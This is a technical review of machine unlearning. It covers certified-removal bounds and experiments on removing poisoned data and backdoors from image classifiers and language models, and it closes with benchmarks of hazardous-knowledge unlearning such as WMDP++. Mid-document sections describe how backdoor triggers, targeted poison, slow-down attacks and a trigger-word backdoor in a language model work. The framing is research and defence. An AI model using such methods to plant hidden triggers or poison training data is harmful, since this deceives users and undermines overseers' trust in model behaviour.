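Test loss is the average error on new examples from the same source, and the best possible loss is the lowest that any model of the same type could reach. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) replaces the arbitrary figure of 0.01 with a general ceiling, α. This ceiling resembles a pass mark, but the developer measures the loss against the best possible model instead of the original, and the ceiling must hold for the worst choice of examples.

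Sekhari and colleagues illustrate the problem with coin flips. For example, a dataset might contain 500 heads (1) and 500 tails (0). The model is the average of the flips, and its excess test loss is the squared distance from the true value of 0.5. The developer can easily remove flips exactly by averaging the rest. But if people delete only heads, the excess loss first exceeds 0.01 after 167 deletions, when the average has fallen to 0.3998.

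Every removal in this example is perfect, so a certified-removal budget would never run out. Retraining would not help, because it gives the same 0.3998. The paper proves that for some problems no algorithm can delete more than a fixed fraction of the dataset without making the model worse, even with access to every remaining example. A developer who reaches that limit has to collect new data or accept a worse model.

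The complaints model has the opposite problem, because the firm must retrain it at the 23rd deletion even though losing 23 typical messages out of 100,000 would hardly affect accuracy. Retraining always lets the developer certify forgetting again after the budget runs out, but it may not restore the accuracy guarantee after excess loss passes the ceiling.

The error bound that Sekhari and colleagues derive for their own method has two parts. They use the same update step as Guo and colleagues but add the noise after the step, in proportion to m²/n². The first part of the bound comes from this noise and grows with √d × m²/n², where d is the number of parameters. Retraining without noise would remove it. The second part grows with m/n and comes from having lost data, so only new data would remove it.

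For convex losses, their method's capacity is at least

constant × n√ε ÷ (d ln(1 ÷ δ))^¼

Doubling the dataset doubles this figure, and multiplying the number of parameters by 10,000 divides it by 10. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the model during training, also allows some deletions without an unlearning step. But the number it allows is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, so the same increase in parameters divides it by 100. The constant in the formula depends on properties of the loss that a developer rarely knows, so the developer can use the formula to see how capacity scales but not to calculate a usable number. The developer still has to test on known-good data to find how many deletions the model can take before it fails.

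Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) removed the dependence on the number of parameters in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*. Their method continues training on the remaining data and then adds noise. For strongly convex losses (those that curve upwards everywhere by at least a set amount), it can delete a number of examples proportional to n√α, and no method can do better except by a constant factor. With α = 0.01, √α is 0.1, so the number it can delete is a fixed share of the dataset. That share was about a sixth in the coin example.

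To reach these capacities, the developer must keep something besides the model. Sekhari and colleagues store the Hessian, while Allouah and colleagues need the remaining training data. Huang and Canonne prove that methods which store only the trained model cannot avoid the √d penalty in general. One reason, given in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026), is that two different datasets can produce the same trained model yet require very different models after the same deletion. The model and the forget set together may therefore not determine the correct model after deletion. A developer who destroys the training data to protect privacy may then be unable to honour later deletion requests accurately.

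### Removing data unlike the rest

The capacities given so far apply when the deleted examples come from the same source as the rest of the data, but poisoned data usually come from a different one. Guo and colleagues had already found in their digit test that oddly shaped 3s and 8s influenced the model far more than typical ones, so removing them used more of the budget. Allouah and colleagues analyse the extreme case.

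Their method saves time because the original model is normally close to the retrained one, so continuing to train it is faster than training from scratch. But they prove that a single example can push the original model arbitrarily far from the retrained one. Suppose a dataset has 999 values of 10 and one planted value of 1,000,000. The average is about 1,010. Without the planted value it is 10, so a search for the correct average would do better to start from zero than from 1,010. A developer can correct an average by subtraction, but most models have no such shortcut.

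A model retrained on the remaining data performs well because those data are clean, so the obstacle here is computing time. Retraining is faster than unlearning when the poison has moved the model further from the clean solution than a newly initialized model would be.

Their remedy changes the original training. At every step, the algorithm discards the largest and smallest gradients for each parameter and averages the rest, so a few extreme examples cannot change the model much. The time needed for later unlearning then no longer depends on how extreme the deleted examples were. In a linear regression on 1,000 synthetic examples, some with shifted labels, unlearning took up to ten times as long after ordinary training as after this robust training.

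The developer must choose the method before training and set how many gradients to ignore by guessing how many examples might be bad. The proof holds only if at most a third of the dataset is bad, and the limit is lower for some loss functions. Ignoring extreme gradients would probably also reduce what the model learns from rare but legitimate examples, which could be missed in an overall average.

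Attackers can also exploit the difficulty of unlearning unusual data. Allouah and colleagues describe earlier work on "slow-down attacks", in which someone plants examples that are hard to unlearn and so triggers retraining. In the garden firm's case, one message with the worst-case value of 0.1 would use as much of the budget as 100 average messages.

### Why the proofs do not carry over to large neural networks

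A neural network's loss is not convex and has many low points, so there is no single retrained model for the update step to approximate. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to certify unlearning without convexity and finds that all require a smooth loss. Most also require the developer to know a numerical limit on how quickly the loss's gradient changes, which is feasible only for simpler models. Model size is another barrier, since the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries.

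The proofs also apply only to the forget set the developer specifies. If a developer finds only 250 of 300 poisoned documents, a valid certificate shows that the model is close to one retrained on data that still includes the other 50. Hazardous knowledge rarely has a complete forget set, so there is usually no suitable retrained model to certify against.

Koloskova and colleagues avoid assumptions about the loss by enforcing limits during unlearning. Their algorithm first scales the model's weights down to a maximum overall size. It then trains on the retained data, capping the size of each gradient and adding random noise at every step. This gives an (ε, δ) certificate for any neural network, but the noise can severely reduce accuracy. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) applied the method to a small image model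 on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. Test accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, where guessing gives 10%, and 300 further steps of ordinary training did not restore it.

The certificate remains valid for such a model because the retrained model used as the reference has gone through the same noisy procedure, and the noise can make both equally inaccurate.

Dolgova and Stich also explain why this kind of certificate cannot guarantee both speed and accuracy. The certificate holds for any starting model, including one with random weights, and it makes the results from two different starting models hard to tell apart. If a given number of steps from the original model guaranteed high accuracy, the same number of steps from a random model would therefore have to give nearly the same accuracy. That would mean training a good model from scratch, so the method could not be faster than retraining.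 The argument applies only to certificates that hold for every starting model.

They therefore scale the noise to an estimate of how far apart the original and retrained models are, and add it to one block of parameters at a time. This greatly reduced the collapse in their image experiments, but the certificate holds only if the estimate is right. Other recent work also tries to avoid setting the noise for the worst case. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) sets it according to the data that remain, and *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) sets it according to the example deleted. Benarroch and colleagues tested their approach on features from a frozen, pretrained image network, much as Guo and colleagues had done. Ren and colleagues still regard non-convexity as a key barrier to certifying large models.

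### Residual knowledge

A certificate compares two probability distributions over models, but the developer releases one particular model, and users can probe it with inputs that differ slightly from the deleted examples. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, test for what they call residual knowledge. They make slightly altered copies of a deleted image and calculate

share that the unlearned model classifies correctly ÷ share that a retrained model classifies correctly

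If the unlearned model recognises 60 of 100 altered copies and the retrained model recognises 40, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still has information about the deleted image. In tests on CIFAR-10, with alterations too small for people to notice, this residual knowledge appeared around more than 7% of the deleted images.

A smaller test with five classes compared three methods that come with some kind of certificate. The retrained model scored 94.8% on test images. The update step from certified removal scored 91.8%, and a method that adds noise to the weights scored 88.8%. The third method, which treats the network as approximately linear, scored 95.4% and came closest to the retrained model on the standard measures. Yet its residual-knowledge ratio stayed above 1, a problem that a developer relying on those measures would have missed. The network was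 not convex, so the proof by Guo and colleagues did not apply to it, and the test shows more about how the methods behave in practice than about how valid certificates fail.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that certified models must sometimes disagree with retrained ones on altered inputs, but the probability they guarantee is tiny, at most about 0.03% when ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. The proof also assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. Their experiments are much stronger evidence than the proof.

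One proposal is further training that raises the model's error on altered copies of the deleted images while preserving its performance on the retain set. On CIFAR-10, this gave a test accuracy of 92.6%, against 93.3% for the retrained model. For larger alterations, the model recognised the altered images less often than a retrained model would. A developer normally has no retrained model to compare with and so cannot tell when to stop this training. Protecting against larger alterations also makes the training loss less smooth, which raises the ε that the developer can certify and so weakens the guarantee that the model matches a retrained one.

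## Experiments that remove poisoned training data

A certificate of unlearning covers only the examples in the forget set, and a developer who discovers poisoned data has rarely found all of it. Researchers study this problem by poisoning a model themselves, running an unlearning method on some or all of the poisoned data, and testing the result. The main experiments date from 2024 and use small image classifiers. They show how removal can go wrong, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work on a current language model.

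### Label errors and backdoors

A label error is a training example with the wrong answer, such as a photo of a cat labelled "dog". Enough label errors lower a model's accuracy on correctly labelled data, and unlearning them should restore it. An early study, *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), flipped labels in the training data of a network that would otherwise have scored 87%. Flipped labels reduce accuracy, so the study could use accuracy on held-out data alone to measure both how much harm each method had undone and how much ability was left. No method undid the harm completely.

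A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker adds the same trigger to some training examples and gives them all one chosen label. If the trigger is a white patch in the corner and the label is "aeroplane", the model learns to call any picture with the patch an aeroplane but handles other pictures normally. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) retrained backdoored classifiers without any of the poison. This removed the backdoor almost entirely, but accuracy on ordinary test images rose by an average of only 0.19 points. The garden firm's test of 2,000 questions, with a standard error of about half a point, could not detect a difference that small. A backdoored model can therefore easily pass a test on known-good data.

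The developer needs two measurements:

- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model answers correctly. This is its retained performance.
- Corrected accuracy is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model answers correctly, judged by the true answer and not the attacker's.

Corrected accuracy is a stricter measure than the attack's success rate. If a model labels a truck with the patch as a frog instead of the class the attacker chose, the attack has failed, but the label is still wrong.

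Suppose an attacker slips documents into the garden firm's collection that always pair the phrase "the old Kentish way" with advice to use far too much fertiliser. Few customers type the phrase, so the chatbot still scores 90% on gardening. The firm can add the phrase to the same 2,000 questions and run them again. If the score drops to 20%, the backdoor works. After successful unlearning, the chatbot should score close to 90% with or without the phrase.

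The firm can run the second test only if it knows the phrase. For some kinds of poison, only the attacker knows which inputs to test.

| Kind of poison | What it does to the model | Does clean accuracy reveal it? | What else to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | Wrong answers on the mislabelled examples, and a general loss if there are many | Only if there are many | The mislabelled examples, with correct labels |
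| Labels swapped between two classes | Confusion of those two classes | Yes, but an overall average may hide it | Each of the two classes separately |
| Backdoor | The attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears | No | Inputs with the trigger |
| Targeted poison | The attacker's answer on a few chosen inputs | No | The chosen inputs, if known |
| Indiscriminate poison | Lower accuracy in general | Yes | – |

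### When the developer finds only part of the poison

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied what a developer can do after finding only some of the bad data. They assumed the developer inspects a random sample of the training set, so the poison found is typical of the poison missed.

In a backdoor experiment on CIFAR-10, researchers put a small white patch on 500 of the 50,000 training images and relabelled those 500 as class zero. In a second experiment, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. They then gave five unlearning methods a random 10% of the bad images, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured corrected and clean accuracy on new images. They also ran both kinds of experiment on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, altering 1% of the images each time.

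One of the five methods was retraining from scratch without the identified images. It gave the best corrected accuracy of the five when all the bad images had been identified, but it brought no improvement on the backdoor until the developer had identified about 80% of the poison. For the swapped labels, results improved steadily as the developer identified more of the bad images.

The difference comes from what the model learns from each bad example. It learns the same simple rule from every backdoored image, that the patch means class zero, and it needs few examples to do so. When the developer finds 80% of 500 poisoned images, 100 remain. In a smaller experiment by Goel and colleagues, a backdoor worked with only 100 poisoned images in total. The model therefore learns the backdoor again when it is retrained on the remaining data. By contrast, each swapped label adds a little separate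 confusion, so removing each one helps a little.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, extended this by classifying unlearning tasks by how much of the bad data has been found and how much the bad examples have in common. Retraining fails most abruptly when the examples share a strong pattern and the developer has found only some of them. Random label errors that stay in the data do less harm, because the model may memorise the wrong labels without applying them to anything else.

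Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which does no retraining, was the only one of the five methods to remove the backdoor when 10% of the poison had been identified. It estimates how important each parameter is to the identified poison and to the training data as a whole, then shrinks the parameters that are disproportionately important to the identified poison. The undiscovered poison has little effect on this comparison because it is a small part of the dataset.

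SSD did not help with the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found a likely reason in the importance ratios. For the backdoor, a few parameters had ratios as high as 800, while for the swapped labels no ratio reached 200. A backdoor seems to be concentrated in a few parameters that a developer can weaken, whereas confusion between cats and dogs is spread through the network.

SSD also lowered clean accuracy in the backdoor experiments, by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. Both losses exceed the garden firm's 3-point margin. The other four methods changed clean accuracy by less than a point. Three of those four, as well as retraining, would have passed a test of retained performance even though the backdoor still worked for most of the shares tested.

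The results also depend on the number of classes. On medical scans with only two labels, a method called SCRUB removed the backdoor with much less of the poison identified, although it had done poorly on CIFAR. SCRUB pushes the model away from its original answers on the identified images. When there are only two labels, moving away from the wrong answer means moving toward the right one, so a developer should not expect the same success with ten labels.

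A test on new images alone can miss leftover harm. When Goel and colleagues swapped only a few labels, they saw no clear effect on new images of the two classes, but the models still misclassified the mislabelled training images. They recommend testing on both kinds of image.

### Potion and its averages

Potion refines SSD. Schoepf and colleagues changed the calculation of importance so that it produces fewer extreme values, which makes it less likely to weaken a parameter that the model needs. They also added a stopping rule. The algorithm weakens a few parameters, checks how often the model still gives the attacker's label to the identified poison, and repeats until that rate falls to a fifth of its starting value. Aiming for zero would harm the model, because about a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images actually belong to the attacker's class and only a damaged model would get those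 wrong.

The experiments tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images (0.2%, 1% or 2% of the data) and with 10% to 100% of the poison identified. "Poison healed" is corrected accuracy as a percentage of what a model retrained without any poison achieves.

| Method | Poison healed, average | Share of the original harm undone | Change in clean accuracy | Poison healed when all of it is known |
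|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.24% | 0% | 0 | 18.24% |
| Retraining | 40.68% | 27% | +0.04 points | 99.99% |
| SSD | 83.41% | 80% | −5.68 points | 85.89% |
| Potion | 93.72% | 92% | −1.41 points | 94.50% |

The untouched model already scores 18.24%, because some triggered images belong to the attacker's class and the trigger does not always work. The third column corrects for this, in the same way as measuring MMLU scores relative to chance accuracy. With this correction, retraining undid only about a quarter of the harm on average.

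That average combines cases where the developer has found all the poison with cases where some was missed. When all of it has been found, retraining heals 99.99% and clearly beats Potion. If the ten shares count equally, retraining averages about 34% over the other nine, while Potion stays near 94% across all ten. A developer who trusts the list of poisoned examples should retrain if that is practical, but one who suspects the list is incomplete has good reason to prefer Potion.

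Part of Potion's advantage over SSD comes from its stopping rule. With that rule as the only change, SSD healed 87.52% and lost 3.76 points. In some SSD runs, clean accuracy also fell by up to 20 points, which the average doesn't show but which matters to a developer who releases the model from a single run.

Harder triggers and larger datasets reduce the benefit. Schoepf and colleagues also tested a different type of network on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, using a faint wave pattern across the whole image as the trigger. Potion raised the share healed from 43.93% to 68.00%, undoing about 43% of the harm. With only one poisoned image identified, Potion healed 68% on the CIFAR sets, but no method could remove a trigger that moved from corner to corner.

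Even 94% may be too low for security, because an attacker can try a trigger many times and may need it to work only once. Schoepf and colleagues say that methods should remove nearly all the poison to be safe in practice.

They did not test label errors, reasoning that mislabelled images have no common feature to unlearn. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues later did, and found that Potion failed badly on random label errors. Their method, REM, adds new neurons to the model, steers what the model learned from the bad data into them, then switches them off. In their experiments on two sets of small images, REM was the only method that performed well on all three kinds of corruption tested, with between 10% and 100% of the bad data identified.

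In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reset the parameters most closely tied to the identified data and then train the model on everything else. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, this gave high corrected accuracy with only 10 of them identified. The other 90 were still in the data used for the last step, which complicates the explanation of why retraining fails. On CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher did better but used much more computing, and Goel and colleagues had found it poor at removing backdoors. The ranking of methods evidently depends on the experiment, so a developer has to test the chosen method on the model in question.

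### Working back from a wrong output

In many real cases, the developer first notices a strange output and has no list of poisoned examples. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one such output and searches for the training examples responsible.

Li and colleagues use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The formula multiplies the slopes of the model's error on the training example and on the example that produced the output, adjusted by the inverse of the Hessian, the curvature matrix also used in certified removal. Influence functions alone are poor at picking out poison, so the researchers calculate every training example's influence on the affected image before and after giving the image a random label and blurring, recolouring or rotating it. These changes break the link between the image and the poison,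 so the influence of poisoned examples drops sharply. A clean example's influence may also drop under one change, but rarely under nearly all of them. The developer therefore flags the examples whose influence drops under almost every change and retrains without them.

The experiments tested three attacks on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets: a patch, an invisible pattern across the image, and Witches' Brew, a targeted attack that alters images imperceptibly and leaves their labels correct. Retraining without the flagged examples brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six settings. The next best detection methods did so in three.

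The procedure also discards many clean examples. For the invisible pattern on CIFAR-10, it flagged all 500 poisoned images, but only 13.3% of the flagged images were poisoned. Removing them all would discard about 3,300 clean images, or 7% of the clean data. Ordinary influence functions also found all 500, but with a precision of 2.9%, so the developer would have discarded about a third of the training set. Using more affected outputs makes the search more precise. On a set of larger photographs with a patch trigger, precision rose from 49% with one affected image to 67% with five.

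Wrongly flagging clean examples as poisoned affects some unlearning methods more than others. Retraining and further training on the remaining data kept clean accuracy high, since a model can usually perform well without a few thousand ordinary images. SSD and SCRUB removed the poison but lost accuracy, because both act directly on every flagged example, including the clean ones. SSD and Potion are therefore better suited to a short list of examples the developer is sure are poisoned, and retraining to a long list of everything suspicious.

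The number of poisoned examples found can also be misleading. In the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' search found only 19.4% of the poison, but removing that part ended the attack. When they removed the other 80.6%, the attack still succeeded every time. With the invisible pattern, they had to remove nearly all of the poison. A developer therefore cannot infer from the share of poison removed that a model is safe, and has to test it on triggered or targeted inputs.

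All of this depends on someone noticing a bad output. Starting instead from a known poisoned training image is less reliable. In the same attack on CIFAR-10, this approach found only 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still succeeded every time.

### When the developer knows all the poison

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight approximate unlearning methods. They gave each method a fairly large computing budget and every poisoned example as the forget set, so the poison did not have to be found first. No method could undo every kind of attack they tried, and which methods succeeded depended on the attack and the task.

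The attacks included indiscriminate poison, which lowers overall accuracy, and targeted poison, which changes the answer for a few chosen images. Another attack put a backdoor in a language model that judged whether a text was positive or negative. The altered training examples taught the model to give the attacker's answer whenever a trigger word, such as "Disney", appeared.

They also invented a harmless kind of poison for testing. The tester adds faint random noise to some training images and keeps a record of it. After unlearning, the tester takes each original image and calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image would raise the model's error fastest. The score for each image is

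(noise · gradient) ÷ (noise level × length of gradient)

where the dot multiplies the two sets of numbers pixel by pixel and adds up the results. If the model has no trace of the noise, the scores average zero with a standard deviation of 1. A higher average shows that the noise has left a mark. The noise barely affects accuracy, so a model could pass both a clean test and a test for backdoors while failing this one. A developer can run it after a single training run, whereas strong membership inference attacks may need hundreds of extra models.

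Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that approximate methods "currently provide limited benefit over retraining". The noise test supports this mainly for deletion requests, where any trace counts as a failure. A developer removing a backdoor can ignore a trace that never changes an answer, but the surviving targeted attacks and backdoors are more serious because they do change answers.

*MUBox* (2025), a later comparison, also gave the unlearning methods all the poisoned data and found that success varies widely with the attack and its settings. One method preserved test accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images but reduced it when removing 5,000. A method that preserves accuracy when removing a small batch of poison therefore may not do so with a larger one.

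### Whether a language model regains displaced facts

Poisoned text can replace correct knowledge as well as add bad behaviour. If false articles teach a model that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, successful unlearning should make it answer "South Africa" again. A model that answers "France" after unlearning has forgotten the false articles but has not recovered the correct answer.

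Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, tested this with 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They started with Llama-3 8B, an open language model that correctly answered 65.84% of questions about these facts. They then corrupted the model by training it further on 3,000 passages, written by GPT-4, that contained false versions of the facts. Unexpectedly, the false facts did more harm when the passages also contained true statements about unrelated subjects. Accuracy fell to 61.46% without these statements and to 44.45% with 25 of them for every five false facts.

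They tried three unlearning methods on the corrupted models: gradient ascent, NPO and KL. KL pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from the corrupted model's. All three methods also trained on general web text as a retain set, but none had access to the correct facts. The table gives the results for passages with 20 unrelated true statements. "Displaced facts" are facts the clean model got right and the corrupted model got wrong, and "surviving facts" are facts both got right.

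| Model | All facts correct | Displaced facts recovered | Displaced facts with a new wrong answer | Surviving facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65.84% | – | – | – |
| Corrupted | 45.72% | – | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 35.29% | 21.28% | 66.31% | 32.12% |
| KL | 41.95% | 39.23% | 49.72% | 26.26% |
| NPO | 63.41% | 73.40% | 20.21% | 3.65% |

These columns omit the displaced facts that kept their false answer, which made up 12.41% of displaced facts after gradient ascent, 11.05% after KL and 6.38% after NPO. Gradient ascent removed most of the false answers, so it would have passed a test that measured only forgetting. But it mostly replaced them with other wrong answers, and it destroyed nearly a third of the correct knowledge that had survived the corruption.

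NPO did much better, and its overall score came within 2.5 points of the clean model's. But more than a quarter of the displaced facts stayed wrong, and the score was that high partly because the unlearned model correctly answered some questions that the clean model had got wrong.

Poisoning damages the model before unlearning begins, so a developer should compare the unlearned model with a version from before the poison, if one exists. KL has a retention ratio of 92% when measured against the corrupted model, which would pass a 90% threshold, but it scores 24 points below the clean model.

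NPO recovered the facts from the corrupted model alone, which suggests that the false text had suppressed the correct knowledge without erasing it. But recovery may have been easier in this experiment because Rezaei and colleagues used LoRA for both the corruption and the unlearning. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the clean knowledge was still intact. False text that a model absorbs during its main training may be harder to undo. Recovery was less successful for facts the clean model had been unsure of, and when the unlearning documents contained a lot of unrelated text.

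There is still little evidence on language models. In the 2025 version of their paper, Rezaei and colleagues describe the recovery of displaced knowledge as largely unexplored and cite the sentiment experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, which used GPT-2, as an exception. The newer studies of partly identified poison, by Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues and by Newatia and colleagues, still use image classifiers.

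### Keeping the known-good data clean

Both measurements require the developer to have test data with correct answers. If the attacker has tampered with the source of that data, a successful repair can look like damage to the model.

Schoepf and colleagues describe how unlearning can appear to damage a model when a developer checks it on the remaining training data. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images carry the backdoor and the developer has found 100. The other 900 are still in the retain set with the attacker's label. Once unlearning removes the backdoor, the model gives those images their true labels, and the check counts these answers as errors except for the tenth or so of images whose true label matches the attacker's. About 810 of 49,900 answers are therefore marked wrong, and measured accuracy falls by 1.6 points. That is more than the 1.41 points of real accuracy that models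 lost on average with Potion. A developer who chose settings by this measure would stop too early and leave part of the backdoor in place.

A small amount of poison in the garden firm's test could have the same effect. Version A lost 70 answers and gained 30 on 2,000 questions. The upper limit on its loss was 2.8 points, within the 3-point margin, so it passed. Suppose the official answer to another 20 of those questions, 1% of the test, is the attacker's advice. The original chatbot gives that advice and the repaired one does not, so the count becomes 90 lost and 30 gained. The upper limit rises to 3.9 points, and the firm rejects a good model for losing 20 marks that a version with the backdoor would have kept.

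The best protection is to take known-good data from somewhere the attacker could not reach. The firm could have its own gardeners write the questions, or use a collection it saved before the suspect documents arrived. It should set the questions aside before training. Inspecting a random sample of the training data, as Goel and colleagues suggest, is a good way to find poison. But the model has already trained on the items that pass, so its score on them would be too high.

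If the firm has to draw the test from a doubtful source, it can calculate how many items to inspect. When a share r of the items is bad and the inspector recognises every bad one, the chance of finding none in n random items is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad, the inspector has to check 299 items and find nothing wrong. For 0.1%, the inspector would have to check 2,995 items, which is more than the firm's whole test, so the firm may as well check every question. If the inspector notices only half of the bad items, the number of checks roughly doubles.

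People can find wrong answers by inspecting the training data, but inspection does not work against attacks such as Witches' Brew, whose poisoned images have correct labels and look normal. For such attacks, knowing where the data came from is more useful than inspecting it.

In the paired comparison, only questions on which the two models differ affect the measured loss, so in this example the firm needs to recheck 120 answers instead of 2,000. The reviewer should judge the official answers without knowing which model agreed with them, and should check the gains as carefully as the losses. Here that review would find the 20 poisoned questions. Removing them brings the upper limit back to about 2.8 points, and version A passes.

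## Tests on harmless knowledge close to what was removed

Margins for individual topics can still miss the loss of a small subject. Suppose the garden firm has 2,000 known-good questions, 200 of them on pest control, and 20 of those 200 ask how to store and use legal pesticides safely. The original chatbot gets 18 of the 20 right, while the unlearned one can only guess and gets 5. If nothing else changes, the overall score falls by 0.65 points, which is within the firm's margin of 3. The pest control score falls by 6.5 points, with an upper limit of 9.4, which is within the topic margin of 10. The firm would therefore release a chatbot that has lost its knowledge of how to handle legal pesticides safely.

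Unlearning is most likely to damage harmless knowledge that is close to its target, because the two share facts and vocabulary. Boundary questions, which cover the harmless topics nearest the target, test for this damage. Most of the evidence about these questions comes from attempts to remove knowledge of hazardous biology.

### What an MMLU average misses

Li and colleagues wanted to publish the WMDP questions without releasing dangerous information, so the academics and consultants who wrote them asked about precursors to hazardous knowledge, its components and closely related topics, but not the hazards themselves. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost over $200,000 to develop. Unlearning is meant to remove this expert knowledge, and with it the ability to help build a weapon, while preserving as much general knowledge of biology and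 computing as possible. The questions mostly avoid defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols, because a model without it would be less useful for legitimate work.

To check what a model had kept, Li and colleagues used MMLU and MT-Bench, in which another model rates written answers. RMU did little damage to the average MMLU score of Zephyr-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, but the results for individual subjects were worse.

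| MMLU questions | Original | After RMU | Share of above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% | 97% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% | 96% |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 89% |
| Computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 50% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 3% |

Only 166 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions are about virology, so when virology accuracy fell to the level of guessing, the overall score dropped by just 0.3 points. Some of the loss in virology may be intended, since Li and colleagues want to remove expert virology, but WMDP does not specify where the loss should stop. Researchers still often rely on the overall score, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* does.

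### One harmless term among the answers

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, showed that even the overall MMLU score was fragile. They replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. The term appears often in the text used for unlearning. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct.

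The right answer was still among the options and the new option was usually absurd, so the change should have made the test easier. The original Zephyr-7B did generally score higher. The version unlearned with RMU lost about 28% across MMLU, which must mean percentage points because its score ended up close to chance.

A single term seems to have been enough to trigger the meaningless activations that RMU trains into a model. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*) later saw something similar when they made models forget the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. After RMU, any capitalised "Challenger" in a question disrupted the model's answer, whatever the subject, but the lower-case word had no effect.

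Thaker and colleagues also joined TOFU questions in pairs, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should remember. A retrained model answers correctly about the remembered author and invents an answer about the other. Two unlearning methods that did well on single questions did much worse on the pairs, because the models tended to refuse to answer either part. Gradient ascent did about equally well on single questions and pairs, but its scores were lower to begin with. *RUBY* (2025) extends the idea to four existing benchmarks, with new questions that mix forgotten and retained information to varying degrees.

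### Boundary questions in WMDP++

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, August 2026) introduces WMDP++, which adds 100 boundary questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity to WMDP, and tests five unlearning methods on two open models. The table gives the biology results for Zephyr-7B. "MMLU biology" means MMLU's high-school and college biology questions.

| Method | WMDP biology | All of MMLU | MMLU biology | Boundary questions |
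|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 98% |
| RMU | 31.7% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 47% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 52.8% | 46.3% | 28% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 42.3% | 37.4% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 45.6% | 47.4% | 60.1% | 67% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 52.7% | 57.7% | 36% |

ELM trains the model to answer as a novice in the subject would. SimNPO is a simpler form of NPO, and OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting update that conflicts with retained data.

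RMU lowered the MMLU score by 1 point and the boundary score by 51 points. The model kept 97% of its above-chance score on MMLU and 94% on MMLU's biology questions, but only 30% on the boundary questions. It kept 16% on WMDP, which tests the dangerous knowledge. By this measure, RMU only weakly separated dangerous knowledge from the harmless knowledge close to it, and testing only MMLU's biology questions would not have revealed the problem. SimNPO did best on the boundary questions, probably because it removed the least knowledge.

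A broad test sometimes detects the damage. On Llama-3-8B, RMU cut the MMLU score from 60.1% to 40.2%, below even SemEval's lenient pass mark of 75% of the original score.

### Whether the questions exaggerate the loss

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote the boundary questions. It listed 25 categories of question in each field of WMDP, then wrote four harmless questions for each category, matching WMDP's style and technical level. Three language models, including GPT-5.2, judged whether the questions were correct, expert-level and harmless. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity questions, because checking the biology questions would have taken too much of specialists' time.

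A fall of 51 points is too large to be explained by sampling error, even with only 100 questions. A bigger weakness is that no expert checked the questions, so some of the biology ones may be wrong or may need the knowledge that RMU was supposed to remove. But Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity questions fell by nearly as much, from 96% to 46% after RMU.

The near-perfect starting scores are odd. Zephyr-7B got 72% on school and college biology but 98% on questions meant for people with doctorates, and Llama-3-8B got all 100 of those right. That could happen if Diamant and colleagues had kept only questions the original models answered correctly, though they describe no such step. This selection would inflate the loss, because some of the correct answers would be luck. Suppose a model reliably answers 60% of four-option questions correctly and picks at random on the rest. It scores 70%,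 and one in seven of its correct answers is luck. If it were retested on only the questions it got right, with new random picks, it would score about 89% even if unlearning had removed nothing. In this example, selection would account for only 11 of the 51 points lost.

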